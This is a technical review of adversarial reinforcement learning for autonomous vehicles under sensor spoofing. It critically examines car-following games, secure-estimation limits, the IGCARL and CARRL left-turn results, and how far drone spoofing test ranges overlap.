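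The obvious remedy is to make the car respond to the gap as well. Many car-following laws do this. In Gipps' model, for example, which Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Car-Following Models*, the follower chooses a speed from which it could still stop safely behind the leader. The simplest way to repair the General Motors law is to add a term:

acceleration = λ × (estimated speed of leader − own speed) + k × (measured gap − safe gap)

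With k = 0.25 per second squared, a constant bias of 0.5 m/s no longer closes the gap indefinitely. The car settles 2 metres too close, where the two terms balance. But the car now depends on the gap reading too, so if an attacker makes the gap look 5 metres longer than it is, the car settles another 5 metres closer.

### Two learners with memory

The car and the attacker each use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s. After every step, the learner moves its estimate towards

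reward received + γ × highest Q available in the next situation

where γ is the discount factor. Each learner normally takes the action with the highest Q, and occasionally a random one to find out whether something else works better. It also stores its past experiences and trains on random samples of them.

The car's situation consists of its own recent weights and the recent deviations from the safe gap, while the attacker's consists of its own recent biases and the same deviations. Neither side observes the other's choices. Weights, biases and deviations all vary continuously, so there are too many possible histories to list in a table. Each side therefore uses an LSTM network to summarize its history and bases its choice on that summary.

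The car's list does not include the current sensor readings, so the learner cannot compare the camera with the beacon and reject whichever looks wrong. It has to infer which sensor is false from the consequences, such as the gap shrinking whenever the beacon had a high weight. That inference works only if the gap measurement is accurate. The simulator computes the gap from the cars' true positions, but a real car would measure it with its radar or camera, and the attacker in this model can falsify both.

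The two learners update at the same time, which risks cycling. Ferdowsi and colleagues state that the process converges to a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, a pair of randomised strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. They did not check this by freezing the car's learner and training a new attacker against it, which would have shown whether a better attack remained.

### What the simulations found

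In the first simulation the attacker could falsify only the beacon. The car learned to give more weight to the other three sensors, even though the beacon was the least noisy. Regret rose during the first steps and fell to zero within 100 seconds. The attacker did not always falsify the reading by the full 1 m/s allowed, which Ferdowsi and colleagues interpret as a way of increasing the expected deviation.

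Ignoring the beacon can explain only part of this result. It prevents further harm, but under this car-following law the gap stays wherever the attack pushed it. For regret to return to zero, later errors in the opposite direction must have cancelled the earlier ones. The paper does not explain what caused the later errors. The learner may have exploited biases that happened to push the gap back, or noise may have pushed it back.

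In the second simulation, the attacker could falsify all four readings and kept its biases close to the bounds. The car put most of its weight on one sensor for short periods and then switched, apparently to make itself harder to predict. Regret rose abruptly in the first 10 seconds. The deviation from the safe gap approached 10 metres and then levelled off. Ferdowsi and colleagues accept that the car's estimate cannot be robust when every sensor is under attack, and they suggest feeding the deviation back into the car-following law, much like the repair above.

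The calculation above suggests that the levelling off reflects a weak attacker rather than a successful defence by the car. By adding almost 0.5 m/s to every reading, the attacker could have moved the gap by nearly 50 metres in 100 seconds, and no choice of weights would have prevented it. The learned attacker either never found this simple attack or did not persist with it. The 10 metres is therefore not an upper limit on the harm possible within these bounds.

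The third comparison was with a Kalman filter that was given each sensor's noise level and used fixed weights. Both cars settled at a constant deviation, and the learner's was smaller. The filter had the advantage of being given the noise levels, which the learner had to discover, but it did not account for an attacker, as some simple rules do. Putting all the weight on the camera limits the error to 0.5 m/s, noise aside, without any training. Taking the median of the four readings, which here means averaging the middle two, largely removes the effect of one false sensor without identifying it. Ferdowsi and colleagues tested neither rule, so their results do not show that learning was necessary.

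In the two attack simulations, the car faced the same attacker it was learning against. The results show how well the car and the attacker adapted to each other during their first 100 seconds, but provide no evidence of how the car would perform against a different attacker.

*Convergence of Communications, Control, and Machine Learning for Secure and Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (Zeng, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version of the experiment, a simulation in which the attacker falsifies sensors 1, 3 and 4. The learner responds by raising the weight on sensor 2 almost to 1. This is the right response to that attack, but if a new attacker falsified sensor 2 by 1 m/s instead, nearly all of that error would enter the trained car's estimate. That is about four times the 0.25 m/s error of an untrained car that weights the sensors equally. The trained car could recover by continuing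 to learn on the road, provided it still had an accurate measure of the gap to learn from.

### When no controller can recover the truth

The experiment with three false sensors also raises a more basic question, which is how any method could identify the one accurate reading among four. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out when this is possible. Suppose p noise-free sensors all measure the same quantity, and an attacker can make up to q of them report anything at all. The true value is guaranteed to be recoverable only if

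2q < p

More than half of the sensors must be accurate, so a car with four sensors can tolerate at most one false reading.

To see why, suppose the leader is driving at 20 m/s and the attacker raises two of the four readings to 21. The car receives 20, 20, 21 and 21. Now suppose the leader is driving at 21 m/s and the attacker lowers the other two readings to 20. The car receives the same four numbers. Any rule for combining them, whether a formula or a neural network, must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them. The best it can do is answer 20.5, which is wrong by 0.5 m/s in both cases. If only one sensor can be false, readings of 20, 20, 20 and 21 have only one explanation, and the median gives the correct answer.

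The full theorem covers moving vehicles and sensors that measure different things. The vehicle's true state is recoverable if, for every pair of different starting states, more than 2q sensors would each give different readings at some point as the vehicle moves. When all p sensors measure the same speed, any difference in speed affects all of them, so the condition reduces to the simple rule that p must exceed 2q. Sensors on real vehicles usually overlap less. If only two sensors respond to a difference in heading, falsifying one is enough to make the heading uncertain, however many other sensors the vehicle carries. The safety filter that Tan and colleagues tested on a drone tolerates one false measurement out of eight, whereas eight sensors measuring the same quantity could tolerate three.

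Fawzi and colleagues prove that the number of false sensors a system can tolerate is always less than half the total, however many readings it collects. This number stops rising after n time steps, where n is the number of variables in the vehicle's state. An attacker who falsifies half the sensors can make them report a complete alternative journey that obeys the same physics as the real one, so a controller with memory cannot detect a contradiction in it.

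The theorem assumes that the attacker always corrupts the same sensors and can add biases of any size, and that nothing is known in advance about the vehicle's starting state. Fawzi and colleagues mention that a limit on the attacker or some prior knowledge would change the problem, but they do not pursue either. Both matter for adversarial training. In the second simulation of Ferdowsi and colleagues, all four readings were false, far more than the theorem allows. The car could not recover the true speed, but the bounds still let it keep its error to 0.5 m/s by relying on the camera.

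The same reasoning shows that no method using only the four readings can guarantee an error below 0.5 m/s in that simulation. If all four readings are 20.5 m/s, the leader may be driving at 20 m/s with a bias of +0.5 on every sensor, or at 21 m/s with a bias of −0.5. The attacker can maintain either deception indefinitely, so neither more training nor a longer memory helps.

The learner in the 2023 version most likely identified the one accurate sensor out of four by using information other than the four readings. If it received the gap deviations, as in the 2018 design, it could have checked its speed estimate against the changing gap. The limit also describes only the worst case, and three false readings may be easier to spot when they contradict one another.

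Ferdowsi, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *Cyber-Physical Security and Safety of Autonomous Connected Vehicles*, turned this idea into an explicit check. Their car calculates the leader's speed a second time from the gap:

leader's speed = own speed + (change in gap) / T

It then compares each reported speed with the result. A multi-armed bandit, a learner that repeatedly chooses among fixed options and increasingly picks those that have worked best, selects which group of speed sensors to use. In simulation, when the attacker falsified one of four sensors, the bandit most often chose the group made up of the other three. It recognised attacks within 4 seconds, which the paper calls fast enough because the car covers 80 metres in that time, the same distance as the safe gap. This leaves no margin, because if the leader stopped dead and the follower failed to brake for those 4 seconds, the follower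 would reach the leader just as it recognised the attack.

Some delay is hard to avoid, because the change in the gap over a single step is a noisy measure of speed. If each gap reading has a typical error of 10 centimetres, the speed calculated from two readings taken 0.1 seconds apart has a typical error of 1.4 m/s, which is larger than most of the biases in the 2018 experiment. Taking the readings 5 seconds apart reduces the error to about 0.03 m/s. The check is therefore much better at detecting a bias that lasts for several seconds than a brief one.

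Adding the gap as a fifth reading of the leader's speed would still not satisfy the rule if three of the five readings were false, since twice three is more than five. The gap has to be a measurement that the attacker cannot falsify. This was true by construction in the simulation, but on a real car it is an assumption about the hardware and the attacker that training cannot make true.

No adversarial training algorithm can teach a controller to distinguish two situations that produce identical readings. For that, the controller needs further information, such as data from a protected sensor or a state reconstructed from readings taken before the attack. Training can still teach the controller to act sensibly when it is uncertain, for example by leaving a longer gap, and can teach it which explanation of the readings was usually correct during training.

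Learning which sensors are usually falsified can make the controller less accurate when the attacker changes. Suppose the training attacker always falsifies the beacon and the roadside sensor. When the camera and radar read 20 m/s and the other two read 21, the controller learns to estimate 20, which is always correct during training. A new attacker then lowers the camera and radar readings from 21 to 20. The controller receives the same four numbers and again estimates 20, which is now wrong by 1 m/s. A plain average of the four readings would be 20.5 m/s, an error of only 0.5 m/s.

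## What the training attacker aims at and when it strikes

In the car-following experiment, the attacker could earn reward without causing a crash and could falsify readings at every step. In IGCARL (intelligent general-sum constrained adversarial reinforcement learning), a newer driving system that Fan and colleagues published in October 2025, the attacker earns reward only for collisions. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, published in January 2026 by several of the same researchers, describes another system, CARRL (criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning). Its attacker has the same goal but may strike only five times per journey.

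Both systems train a car in SUMO, a traffic simulator, to make an unprotected left turn, crossing oncoming traffic that no signal stops. The controller sets only the acceleration, between −7.6 and 7.6 m/s². It receives 26 numbers: the car's own speed and heading, and the distance, direction, speed and heading of each of the six nearest vehicles. A journey lasts at most 30 steps.

### Lowering the reward or causing a crash

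At each step, the controller in both systems receives

reward = speed / 15 − (1 if the car collides, otherwise 0)

where speed is in metres per second and 15 m/s is the top speed. A zero-sum attacker earns the negative of this. Suppose the car normally averages 13 m/s, which is worth about 0.87 per step and 26 over a full journey. A crash halfway through leaves it with about 12. If false readings keep it standing still from the start, it ends up with 0. A zero-sum attacker therefore gains more from a parked car than from a wrecked one.

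Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) raised this objection in *Less is More*, an earlier study of attacks on the same left turn, and they too rewarded their attacker only for collisions. In their simulations, the controller's reward was a poor measure of danger. Without an attack, a PPO controller earned a reward of 25.69 per journey and crashed in 10% of journeys. False readings that pushed it towards random actions cut the reward to 16.90 and raised the crash rate to 46%. The collision-seeking attacker cut the reward only a little further, to 15.65, but raised the crash rate to 96%. The car's average speed rose slightly under this attack, so the controller was earning more than usual until it crashed.

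Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) give a general argument for keeping safety and reward apart in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. They measure safety violations separately from reward and require the average to stay within a set limit. The optimal controller earns the most reward possible within that limit. Any controller that earns more must exceed the limit, or it would have been the optimal one. So an attack that raises an optimal controller's reward must also make it unsafe. For instance, a car may arrive sooner by pulling out in front of traffic it should have let pass.

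On this basis Liu and colleagues propose two attackers, one that maximizes the cost and one that maximizes the reward. The second is also harder to notice, because anyone monitoring the controller's performance would see it improve. Trained controllers are only approximately optimal, so the argument is not guaranteed to hold for them, but reward and safety cost did rise together on a simulated drone task in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026). As the attacks grew larger, average reward rose from 829.0 to 963.9 and safety cost rose from 8.68 to 256.14.

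Giving the attacker its own goal makes the game general-sum, which removes a guarantee on the controller's reward. In a zero-sum game, the reward a controller gets against the best possible attacker is the least it can get against any attacker. Training against a collision-seeking attacker gives no such minimum, because a different attacker might lower the reward further by stranding the car at the junction. The collision reward is also sparse. An attacker that receives 1 for a crash and 0 for everything else, including near misses, learns nothing until it causes its first crash, and it has less to learn from as the controller improves.

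The case for a collision-seeking attacker is still strong when the car's reward consists mostly of speed. This depends on the reward, because with a collision penalty of 100 instead of 1, a zero-sum attacker would also put crashes first.

### Greedy and planned attacks

A greedy attacker chooses each false observation for its immediate effect, for example by picking the one that most changes the controller's current action. Sudden braking is a large change, but on an empty approach road it endangers nobody. A planning attacker can use changes that look harmless at first. If false readings make the car accelerate by an extra 0.5 m/s² for four seconds, it ends up 4 metres further ahead and 2 m/s faster than it would have been, which may be enough to put it in the path of an oncoming car.

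The attacker's goal and its foresight are separate choices. ATLA's attacker, which Zhang and colleagues trained on total reward, plans ahead but is zero-sum. DARRL (defence-aware robust reinforcement learning), the main baseline for both IGCARL and CARRL, has the reverse combination. In *Trustworthy autonomous driving via defense-aware robust reinforcement learning against worst-case observational perturbations*, He, Huang and Lv (2024) designed its attacker to cause collisions, but Fan and colleagues classify it as greedy because it optimizes the false observation for one time step at a time. He, Huang and Lv trained the controller to earn as much reward as possible while limiting how far the attack could change its policy and its safety cost.

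The cost-maximizing attacker that Liu and colleagues propose is one intermediate design. It also picks one false observation at a time, but it bases each choice on an estimate of all the cost still to come if the controller drives undisturbed afterwards. It therefore accounts for the delayed effects of one false reading, but not for the combined effect of several.

To illustrate why planning matters, Fan and colleagues followed one simulated journey under IGCARL's attacker. The four other controllers they plotted, including DARRL, all crashed while crossing the junction, at around steps 15 to 20. Each crash came after several attacked steps, and the action at any single step often changed too little to matter immediately. This one journey shows that small changes can build up to a crash, but not how often they do.

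### Every step or a few

Most of a left turn is uneventful, and the controller usually has time to recover from a false reading on the approach road. In *Less is More*, Fan and colleagues therefore let their attacker decide at each step whether to attack, with a limit on the number of attacks per journey. The attacker's input includes the number of attacks it has left and the action the controller is about to take.

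Across four kinds of controller and two ways of calculating the false readings, the attacker crashed the car in 88% to 98% of test journeys, after an average of two to three and a half attacks. A second attacker, which had to attack at every step, made 17 to 23 attacks per journey and caused crashes in 79% to 100% of them. When the limit was raised from five attacks to ten, the first attacker still used around three.

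In one case the sparse attacker did clearly better, causing crashes in 98% of journeys against 79% for the constant attacker. This is probably because the constant attacker has a harder learning problem, with 20 choices to make per journey instead of three. Attacking at every step should not be a handicap in principle, since the attacker can always target the action that the car was going to take anyway.

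A stronger attack is not always better for training. The argument for sparse attacks is that a controller under constant attack never practises on true readings and may become cautious everywhere instead of only where caution prevents a crash. But sparse attacks give the controller few examples to learn from, and they leave out slow spoofing such as a GPS ramp, which needs far more than five consecutive false readings.

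### Attacks too strong to learn from

Limiting either the number of attacks or their strength can keep the task learnable. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), which deals with hostile traffic rather than false sensor readings, reports that without such limits the hardest scenarios give the controller no useful learning signal and it becomes overly cautious.

The method of Schott and colleagues, described earlier, keeps a fixed share α of the reward at stake attainable in every situation, which also influences the routes the controller learns to prefer. If the attacker always does as much damage as this rule allows, each option is worth α times its clean value (the most a controller could earn without an attack) plus (1 − α) times its worst value (the most it could earn under the most damaging attack). A larger α therefore gives more weight to performance without attacks. Suppose a fast route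 is worth 100 without attack and 20 under the worst attack, while a slower route is worth 90 and 50. With α = 0.6, the fast route scores 68 and the slow one 74, so training favours the slow route. With α = 0.9, the scores are 92 and 86, so training favours the fast route.

This choice between routes disappears if the overall bound is too loose. When the worst attack reduces every route to the same value, the ranking under attack is the same as the ranking without one. The controller can still learn to filter out false readings, but training gives it no incentive to take a safer route. Schott and colleagues therefore recommend a bound that leaves some routes better protected than others.

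Nobody can calculate these values exactly for a neural network, so the method trains another network to estimate how much reward a slightly older copy of the controller would still earn at each attack strength. At every step it tries 40 strengths, each three quarters of the one before, and finds the largest that satisfies the rule. It then draws the actual strength at random from a distribution that exceeds this limit only 1% of the time. With the distribution Schott and colleagues use, the average strength is little more than a fifth of the limit, so the controller mostly trains under fairly mild attacks.

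Schott and colleagues tested the method only on the simulated half-cheetah, not on a vehicle. In their comparison, controllers trained at a single attack strength did worse under clearly weaker attacks as well as under stronger ones. This matters for IGCARL and CARRL because they use fixed perturbation bounds.

### How IGCARL trains the car

IGCARL's attacker is a network trained with soft actor-critic. It receives the true observation and outputs a target action, which is the acceleration the attack is meant to produce in the car. Its reward is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, summed over the journey, so it learns which sequences of accelerations lead to crashes.

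A second stage converts the target action into a false observation. It looks for the bias δ that minimizes

(target action − π(o + δ))²

where o is the true observation and π(o + δ) is the action that the controller takes on the false one. The gradient of this expression shows, for each of the 26 numbers, whether a small increase would bring the action closer to the target or push it further away. The program shifts every number by ε/50 in the helpful direction, recalculates the gradient, and repeats this 50 times, never letting any number move by more than ε. (The IGCARL paper prints the update with a plus sign, which would drive the action away from the target. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* prints the same step with the correct minus.)

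For example, suppose the controller is about to brake at 3 m/s² and the attacker's goal is to make it accelerate at 3 m/s². On a scale from −1 to 1, the action must move from −0.4 to 0.4, a change of 0.8. Suppose also that the action rises by 10 for each unit added to the rescaled distance of the car ahead, and by 6 for each unit subtracted from the rescaled speed of an oncoming car. With ε = 0.05, exaggerating the distance adds 0.5 and understating the speed adds 0.3, which gives the full 0.8. Because the attacker can adjust 26 numbers, it can succeed even against a controller whose action responds less to each one.

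The attacker plans only the sequence of target actions, while the gradient stage works on one step at a time. This division loses little because the controller has no memory, so a false observation affects only the action it produces.

The controller learns to maximize its own driving reward under these attacks, subject to two constraints. The collision-risk constraint uses the attacker's own estimate of how likely an action is to lead to a crash. For the actions that the controller would take on true observations, the average estimate must stay below 0.01. This is meant to keep the car safe when nobody is attacking. The consistency constraint limits the average squared difference between the actions on true and false observations:

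average of (π(o) − π(o + δ))² ≤ 0.01

A weight on each constraint rises for as long as the controller violates it, which makes the violation increasingly costly.

The simulator knows the true observation, so training can compare it with the false one. On the road, the controller receives only the false observation and cannot work out what it would have done given the true one. It can satisfy the constraint only by responding similarly to similar observations, which is the smoothing described earlier. This is reasonable when ε is small. But if a larger bias can make a junction with an oncoming car look like an empty one, the controller has to take the same action in both situations, so the car must either wait at empty junctions or drive into occupied ones.

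### How CARRL trains the car

At every step, CARRL's attacker decides whether to strike and which acceleration to aim for. As in *Less is More*, it has access to the true observation, the controller's intended action and the number of its five attacks that remain. If it strikes, the same gradient stage calculates the false observation.

CARRL uses PPO to train a single network with two outputs to make these decisions. When the attacker doesn't attack, its choice of target acceleration has no effect on the car, so what happens next can't be used to judge that choice. CARRL therefore updates the target output only on steps with an attack, while it updates the timing output on every step.

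A limit of five attacks per 30-step journey means at most one step in six is attacked. The controller learns with soft actor-critic from batches of stored steps, and a batch drawn at random would contain few attacked ones. CARRL therefore stores attacked and unattacked steps in separate replay buffers and draws 32 steps from each to make a 64-step batch. If the attacker uses all five attacks, a given attacked step is five times as likely to be drawn as a given unattacked one.

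CARRL's consistency constraint resembles IGCARL's, but it compares the probabilities of all possible actions instead of a single action. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The average divergence over attacked steps must stay below 0.1. Unattacked steps are excluded because their two observations are the same and their divergence is zero, so including them would halve the average and allow twice as much inconsistency under attack. CARRL has no counterpart to IGCARL's collision-risk constraint and relies on the unattacked half of each batch to preserve ordinary driving.

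The attacker and the controller train in alternating phases. To test the choice of sparse attacks, the researchers also trained a version of CARRL whose attacker strikes at every step. This version crashed more often than CARRL both without attacks and under the five-attack attacker, while under continuous attacks their crash rates were closer. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* attributes the extra crashes to a lack of true observations during training. If so, the timing of the attacks may matter less than the share of clean data. Attacking at every step in only half of the training journeys would have separated the effect of timing from that of clean data.

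### The results and how far to trust them

All the results come from simulation. The first table gives IGCARL's success rates, in per cent, against the kind of attacker used in its training. A journey succeeds if the car reaches its target lane without a collision. SAC-Lag and FNI are safe-driving methods that do not train against an attacker. The last column gives the average speed, in m/s, without an attack.

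| Controller | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.00 | 41.30 | 3.50 | 1.00 | 13.05 |
| SAC | 100.00 | 99.20 | 35.38 | 6.50 | 13.11 |
| SAC-Lag | 100.00 | 98.50 | 16.75 | 4.83 | 13.12 |
| FNI | 100.00 | 90.40 | 50.25 | 7.00 | 12.76 |
| DARRL | 98.50 | 97.40 | 57.25 | 68.17 | 12.78 |
| IGCARL | 100.00 | 96.00 | 74.50 | 87.17 | 12.57 |

IGCARL is well ahead of DARRL at the two larger bounds and is only about 4% slower than PPO. The claimed improvement of "at least 27.9%" is a relative gain, since 87.17 is 27.9% more than 68.17, a difference of 19 percentage points. "At least" is true only at the two larger bounds. At 0.01, IGCARL is slightly behind DARRL, and an ordinary SAC controller with no adversarial training beats both.

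The lead at 0.03 is also less certain than it looks, because DARRL's success rate has a standard deviation of 23.30 points at that level. At 0.05, both systems have standard deviations of about 2 points, so the difference is much clearer.

Oddly, IGCARL's success rate in the table is almost 13 points higher when the attacker's bound is 0.05 than when it is 0.03, and DARRL's is 11 points higher. An attacker with the larger bound can use every false observation that the smaller one allows, and more, so its best attack on the same controller must do at least as much harm. Either the table reports controllers trained separately at each bound, or the attacker at 0.05 failed to find attacks that were available to it. Fan and colleagues do not say which. If the attacker missed those attacks, 87.17% overstates the protection.

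The next table gives the corresponding figures for CARRL, with at most five attacks per journey.

| Controller | No attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.07 | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.00 | 17.83 | 12.67 | 10.00 | 12.97 |
| SAC | 89.17 | 43.00 | 12.83 | 9.17 | 12.81 |
| SAC-Lag | 96.33 | 68.00 | 48.17 | 38.67 | 12.68 |
| FNI | 100.00 | 43.67 | 23.33 | 12.67 | 12.62 |
| DARRL | 81.67 | 48.17 | 42.17 | 34.83 | 12.73 |
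| CARRL | 100.00 | 96.33 | 95.60 | 61.33 | 10.98 |

CARRL performs almost perfectly up to a bound of 0.05, but its collision rate then rises from 4.40% to 38.67% at the largest bound. SAC-Lag, the best of the other controllers, crashed in 61.33% of journeys at that bound. CARRL's headline figure, a reduction in collisions of at least 22.66%, is the difference between these two rates in percentage points. IGCARL's headline figure is a relative reduction, which for CARRL would be 37%.

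CARRL's 95.60% and IGCARL's 87.17% are not directly comparable, because the attackers differ and the CARRL experiments do not include IGCARL. Even without an attack, DARRL, the baseline both tables share, succeeds in 98.50% of journeys in the first table and 81.67% in the second. The papers describe the behaviour of the surrounding traffic differently, which may account for part of the gap. In the second table, DARRL is a poor standard for a robust controller because it crashes in 18% of journeys without an attack, and SAC-Lag is the more demanding comparison.

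CARRL's stability is also in doubt. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* reports five training runs per method and 500 test journeys per run, and cites a variation of less than 0.6 points as evidence that its results are reproducible. But the average of five such success rates is always a multiple of 0.04%, and neither 96.33% nor 61.33% is one. Three runs of 200 journeys could produce both figures. At a success rate of 61%, chance alone should make separate sets of 200 journeys differ by about 3 points, but the reported deviation is 0.29 points, so the runs were probably not independent.

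CARRL's clearest drawback is that it drives slowly. Without attacks it averages 10.98 m/s, 15% slower than PPO's 12.97, although both complete every journey. At full braking, a car stops in about 7.9 metres from the lower speed and 11.1 metres from the higher one. Some of CARRL's protection may therefore come from its lower speed, which a speed limit could provide without adversarial training. The experiments do not include an ordinary controller limited to 11 m/s, which would have been a useful comparison. Slow driving is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however, because under the strongest attacks SAC-Lag averaged 11.42 m/s, almost the same as CARRL's 11.28, and still crashed far more often.

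Neither set of results shows which design choice is responsible for the system's performance. IGCARL differs from DARRL in both its attacker and its constraints, and no experiment replaces IGCARL's planning attacker with a greedy one while keeping everything else the same. The results also don't isolate the effect of the attacker's goal, because no version of either system trains against a zero-sum attacker. They are better evidence that the complete systems work against the kinds of attackers they trained with than that the individual parts help for the reasons given.

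### From a list of numbers to a physical sensor

The attackers in both systems can do things that would be hard for a physical spoofer. They alter 26 processed measurements at once, each by its own amount. In a real car, these measurements come from software that combines camera, radar and LiDAR data and tracks each vehicle over time. A spoofer influences only the signal entering one sensor. To make the car in front appear slightly further away, the oncoming car slightly slower and the controlled car's heading slightly different simultaneously, the spoofer would have to control several sensors and predict how the software will process each false signal. Tracking software may also smooth away an error that lasts for a single step.

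The gradient stage also requires access to the controller's network. *Less is More* says its attacker doesn't know the controller's parameters or gradients, but both of its methods of calculating false observations normally use those gradients. Someone who had copied the car's software could calculate the gradients, but a person beside the road with a transmitter would need a substitute network that happened to be similar enough.

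The simulated attacks are too weak in other respects. They can shift a vehicle on the list, but they cannot remove it or add a nonexistent one, as a false LiDAR signal might. The physical size of the permitted shifts is also unclear, because neither paper explains how it scales the readings. If distances are divided by the 200-metre range within which CARRL observes other vehicles, and speeds by the top speed, a bound of 0.05 corresponds to 10 metres and 0.75 m/s. A 10-metre shift would be a serious error in the position of an oncoming car, but it is only a fifth of a 50-metre GPS jump.

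Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, tested an attack that needs no gradients. Their attacker delays readings without changing their content, so the controller may receive an old camera image together with current speed data. The attacker learns when to strike and whether to delay the camera or the numerical data. Like CARRL's attacker, it has a limited budget, earns reward only for collisions and knows which action the controller would take on true readings.

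In CARLA, a driving simulator that produces camera images, this attacker more than doubled the collision rate of the strongest competing attack against a PPO controller, with 17.8% fewer attempts. Xiong and Chang introduced the delays in software and used them to test finished controllers, not to train new ones. Their result shows that planning and careful timing remain effective even when the attacker doesn't tailor changes to individual numbers. A consistency constraint that covers only shifts of up to 0.05 doesn't guarantee protection against such delays, because an image from a few steps earlier can differ from the current one by far more.

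## Which spoofing attacks the training covers

Researchers may describe a controller as trained against spoofing whether its training used speed readings off by half a metre per second or GPS positions off by 50 metres. Five properties define a set of training attacks: which sensor the attacker falsifies, how large the bias is, how it changes over time, how long it lasts, and how many sensors the attacker falsifies at once.

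An attack's size is a poor guide to its effect without the other four properties. An outlier test may detect a 20-metre GPS bias that appears at once but miss the same bias if it builds up over a minute. A gyroscope bias that swings back and forth can average zero and still stop a drone from staying level. As the car-following example showed, longer attacks and attacks on more sensors can also do more harm.

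The table compares the studies on these properties. The left-turn column covers both IGCARL, from Fan and colleagues, and CARRL, from *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*.

| Property | Car-following | Left turn | SpecGuard | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Simulated car | Simulated car | Simulated and real drones and rovers | Simulated drone |
| Sensor | Camera, radar, beacon and roadside sensor, for the leader's speed only | No physical sensor; 26 processed numbers | GPS, gyroscope, accelerometer, magnetometer, optical flow, barometer | GPS, gyroscope, accelerometer, magnetometer, optical flow |
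| Size | Up to 0.5 m/s (camera), 1 m/s (radar, beacon) or 1.5 m/s (roadside) | IGCARL 0.01–0.05, CARRL 0.03–0.07, on rescaled numbers | GPS 1–50 m | GPS 1–20 m |
| Pattern over time | Chosen afresh at every step | Chosen afresh at every attacked step | Constant, growing or shrinking | Drifting, oscillating or random, plus ramps and staircases |
| Duration | Any number of steps | IGCARL every step, CARRL at most 5 steps of 30 | Chosen by the training attacker; 10–15 s in the plotted tests | Up to 30 or 60 s, depending on the sensor |
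| Sensors hit together | One or all four | All 26 numbers | One, with one extra test on two | One, with some tests on two |

The attack sizes given for SpecGuard and ARMOR are the ones Dash and colleagues list for their tests. The SpecGuard controller trained on different errors, because state reconstruction first replaces the spoofed readings with estimates.

Even when two studies attack the same sensor, their attacks may barely overlap. The next table gives the test ranges for each sensor on the drones and rovers. A magnetometer measures heading from the Earth's magnetic field, an optical flow sensor measures motion from successive images of the ground, and a barometer measures altitude from air pressure.

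| Sensor | SpecGuard | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | 1–50 m | 1–20 m |
| Gyroscope | 0.5–9.47 rad (29–543°) | 1–90° |
| Accelerometer | 0.5–6.2 (printed as rad/s²) | 0.5–1 m/s² |
| Magnetometer | 90–180° | 10–90° |
| Optical flow | 1–7.07 pixels per frame | 0.1–0.5 m/s |
| Barometer | 0.1 kPa | Not attacked |

The magnetometer ranges share only one value, 90 degrees, so success against one set of attacks is almost no evidence about the other. The optical flow ranges are in different units, and converting between them requires the drone's height, because the same shift in pixels represents twice the speed when the drone flies twice as high. Dash and colleagues' SpecGuard paper uses a unit of angular acceleration for the accelerometer, which is probably a misprint for m/s². Near sea level, a barometer bias of just 0.1 kPa corresponds to about 8 metres of altitude.

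The smallest GPS biases are weak tests of either system. Both evaluations count a mission as successful if the vehicle finishes within 5 metres of its goal. A 3-metre bias could therefore displace the vehicle by the full 3 metres without causing a failure, provided nothing is in the way.

### Small bounds and physical biases

The left-turn attacks have no units because the controller receives rescaled numbers. To convert a bound into a physical bias, one multiplies it by the size of one unit on the rescaled axis:

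physical bias = ε × physical size of one unit

Suppose ε is 0.05 and an oncoming car is 50 metres away, approaching at 12 m/s, so it will arrive in 4.2 seconds. The attacker makes it appear as far away and as slow as the bound allows. The table compares two other common scaling methods with the one assumed earlier, which divides by CARRL's 200-metre sensing range and 15 m/s top speed. The last row assumes standard deviations of 30 metres and 3 m/s.

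| Rescaling | Distance bias | Speed bias | Apparent arrival | Extra time the car seems to have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the maximum | 10 m | 0.75 m/s | 5.3 s | 1.2 s |
| Map the full range to −1 to 1 | 5 m | 0.375 m/s | 4.7 s | 0.6 s |
| Divide by the standard deviation | 1.5 m | 0.15 m/s | 4.3 s | 0.2 s |

The oncoming car covers 14 metres in 1.2 seconds, a distance that could easily determine whether a left turn is safe. It covers only about 2 metres in 0.2 seconds. The same ε can therefore correspond to a dangerous attack or a mild one, depending on a choice unrelated to the attacker.

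Even if we knew the scale, these attacks would not be equivalent to sensor spoofing, because a physical sensor links the numbers together. The 26 numbers include the car's own speed and heading but not its position on the map. If the car measures the distances to its neighbours with radar or LiDAR, a 50-metre GPS bias leaves those distances unchanged, and we can't tell from the controller's training how the car would cope with that bias.

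If the car instead calculates the distances from positions that its neighbours broadcast, a false GPS position shifts all the distances together. Placing the car 10 metres too far forward makes the vehicle ahead seem 10 metres closer and the one behind 10 metres further away. The attackers in IGCARL and CARRL are stronger than a GPS spoofer in this respect, because they can make both vehicles seem further away, which no false position for the car itself could do.

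The perturbations used in training are much smaller than the change needed to hide a vehicle. Suppose the car ahead is 20 metres away and the controller receives the maximum distance of 200 metres when nothing is there. On a scale from 0 to 1, removing that car changes the distance by 0.9, which is 18 times a bound of 0.05.

### Why training cannot simply include everything

Dash and colleagues argue in their SpecGuard paper that training on the full range of physical attacks is impractical. GPS spoofing alone can shift a drone's position by up to 50 metres in either direction along each of three axes, and the effect depends on whether the drone is taking off, cruising, turning or landing. Training would also have to cover attacks on the other sensors in the same detail.

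A rough count shows how quickly the number of possible attacks grows. If the bias on each axis ranges from −50 to 50 metres in steps of 5, there are 21 values per axis and 21 × 21 × 21 = 9,261 combinations. Four phases of flight, three patterns over time and four durations bring the total to 444,528 attacks. Flying each one once for a minute would take 309 days of simulated flight. If the attacker also falsifies the gyroscope, with another 9,261 possible biases, the flight time rises to nearly 8,000 years.

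Simulators can run faster than real time and in parallel, so the number of years matters less than how each new property multiplies the total.

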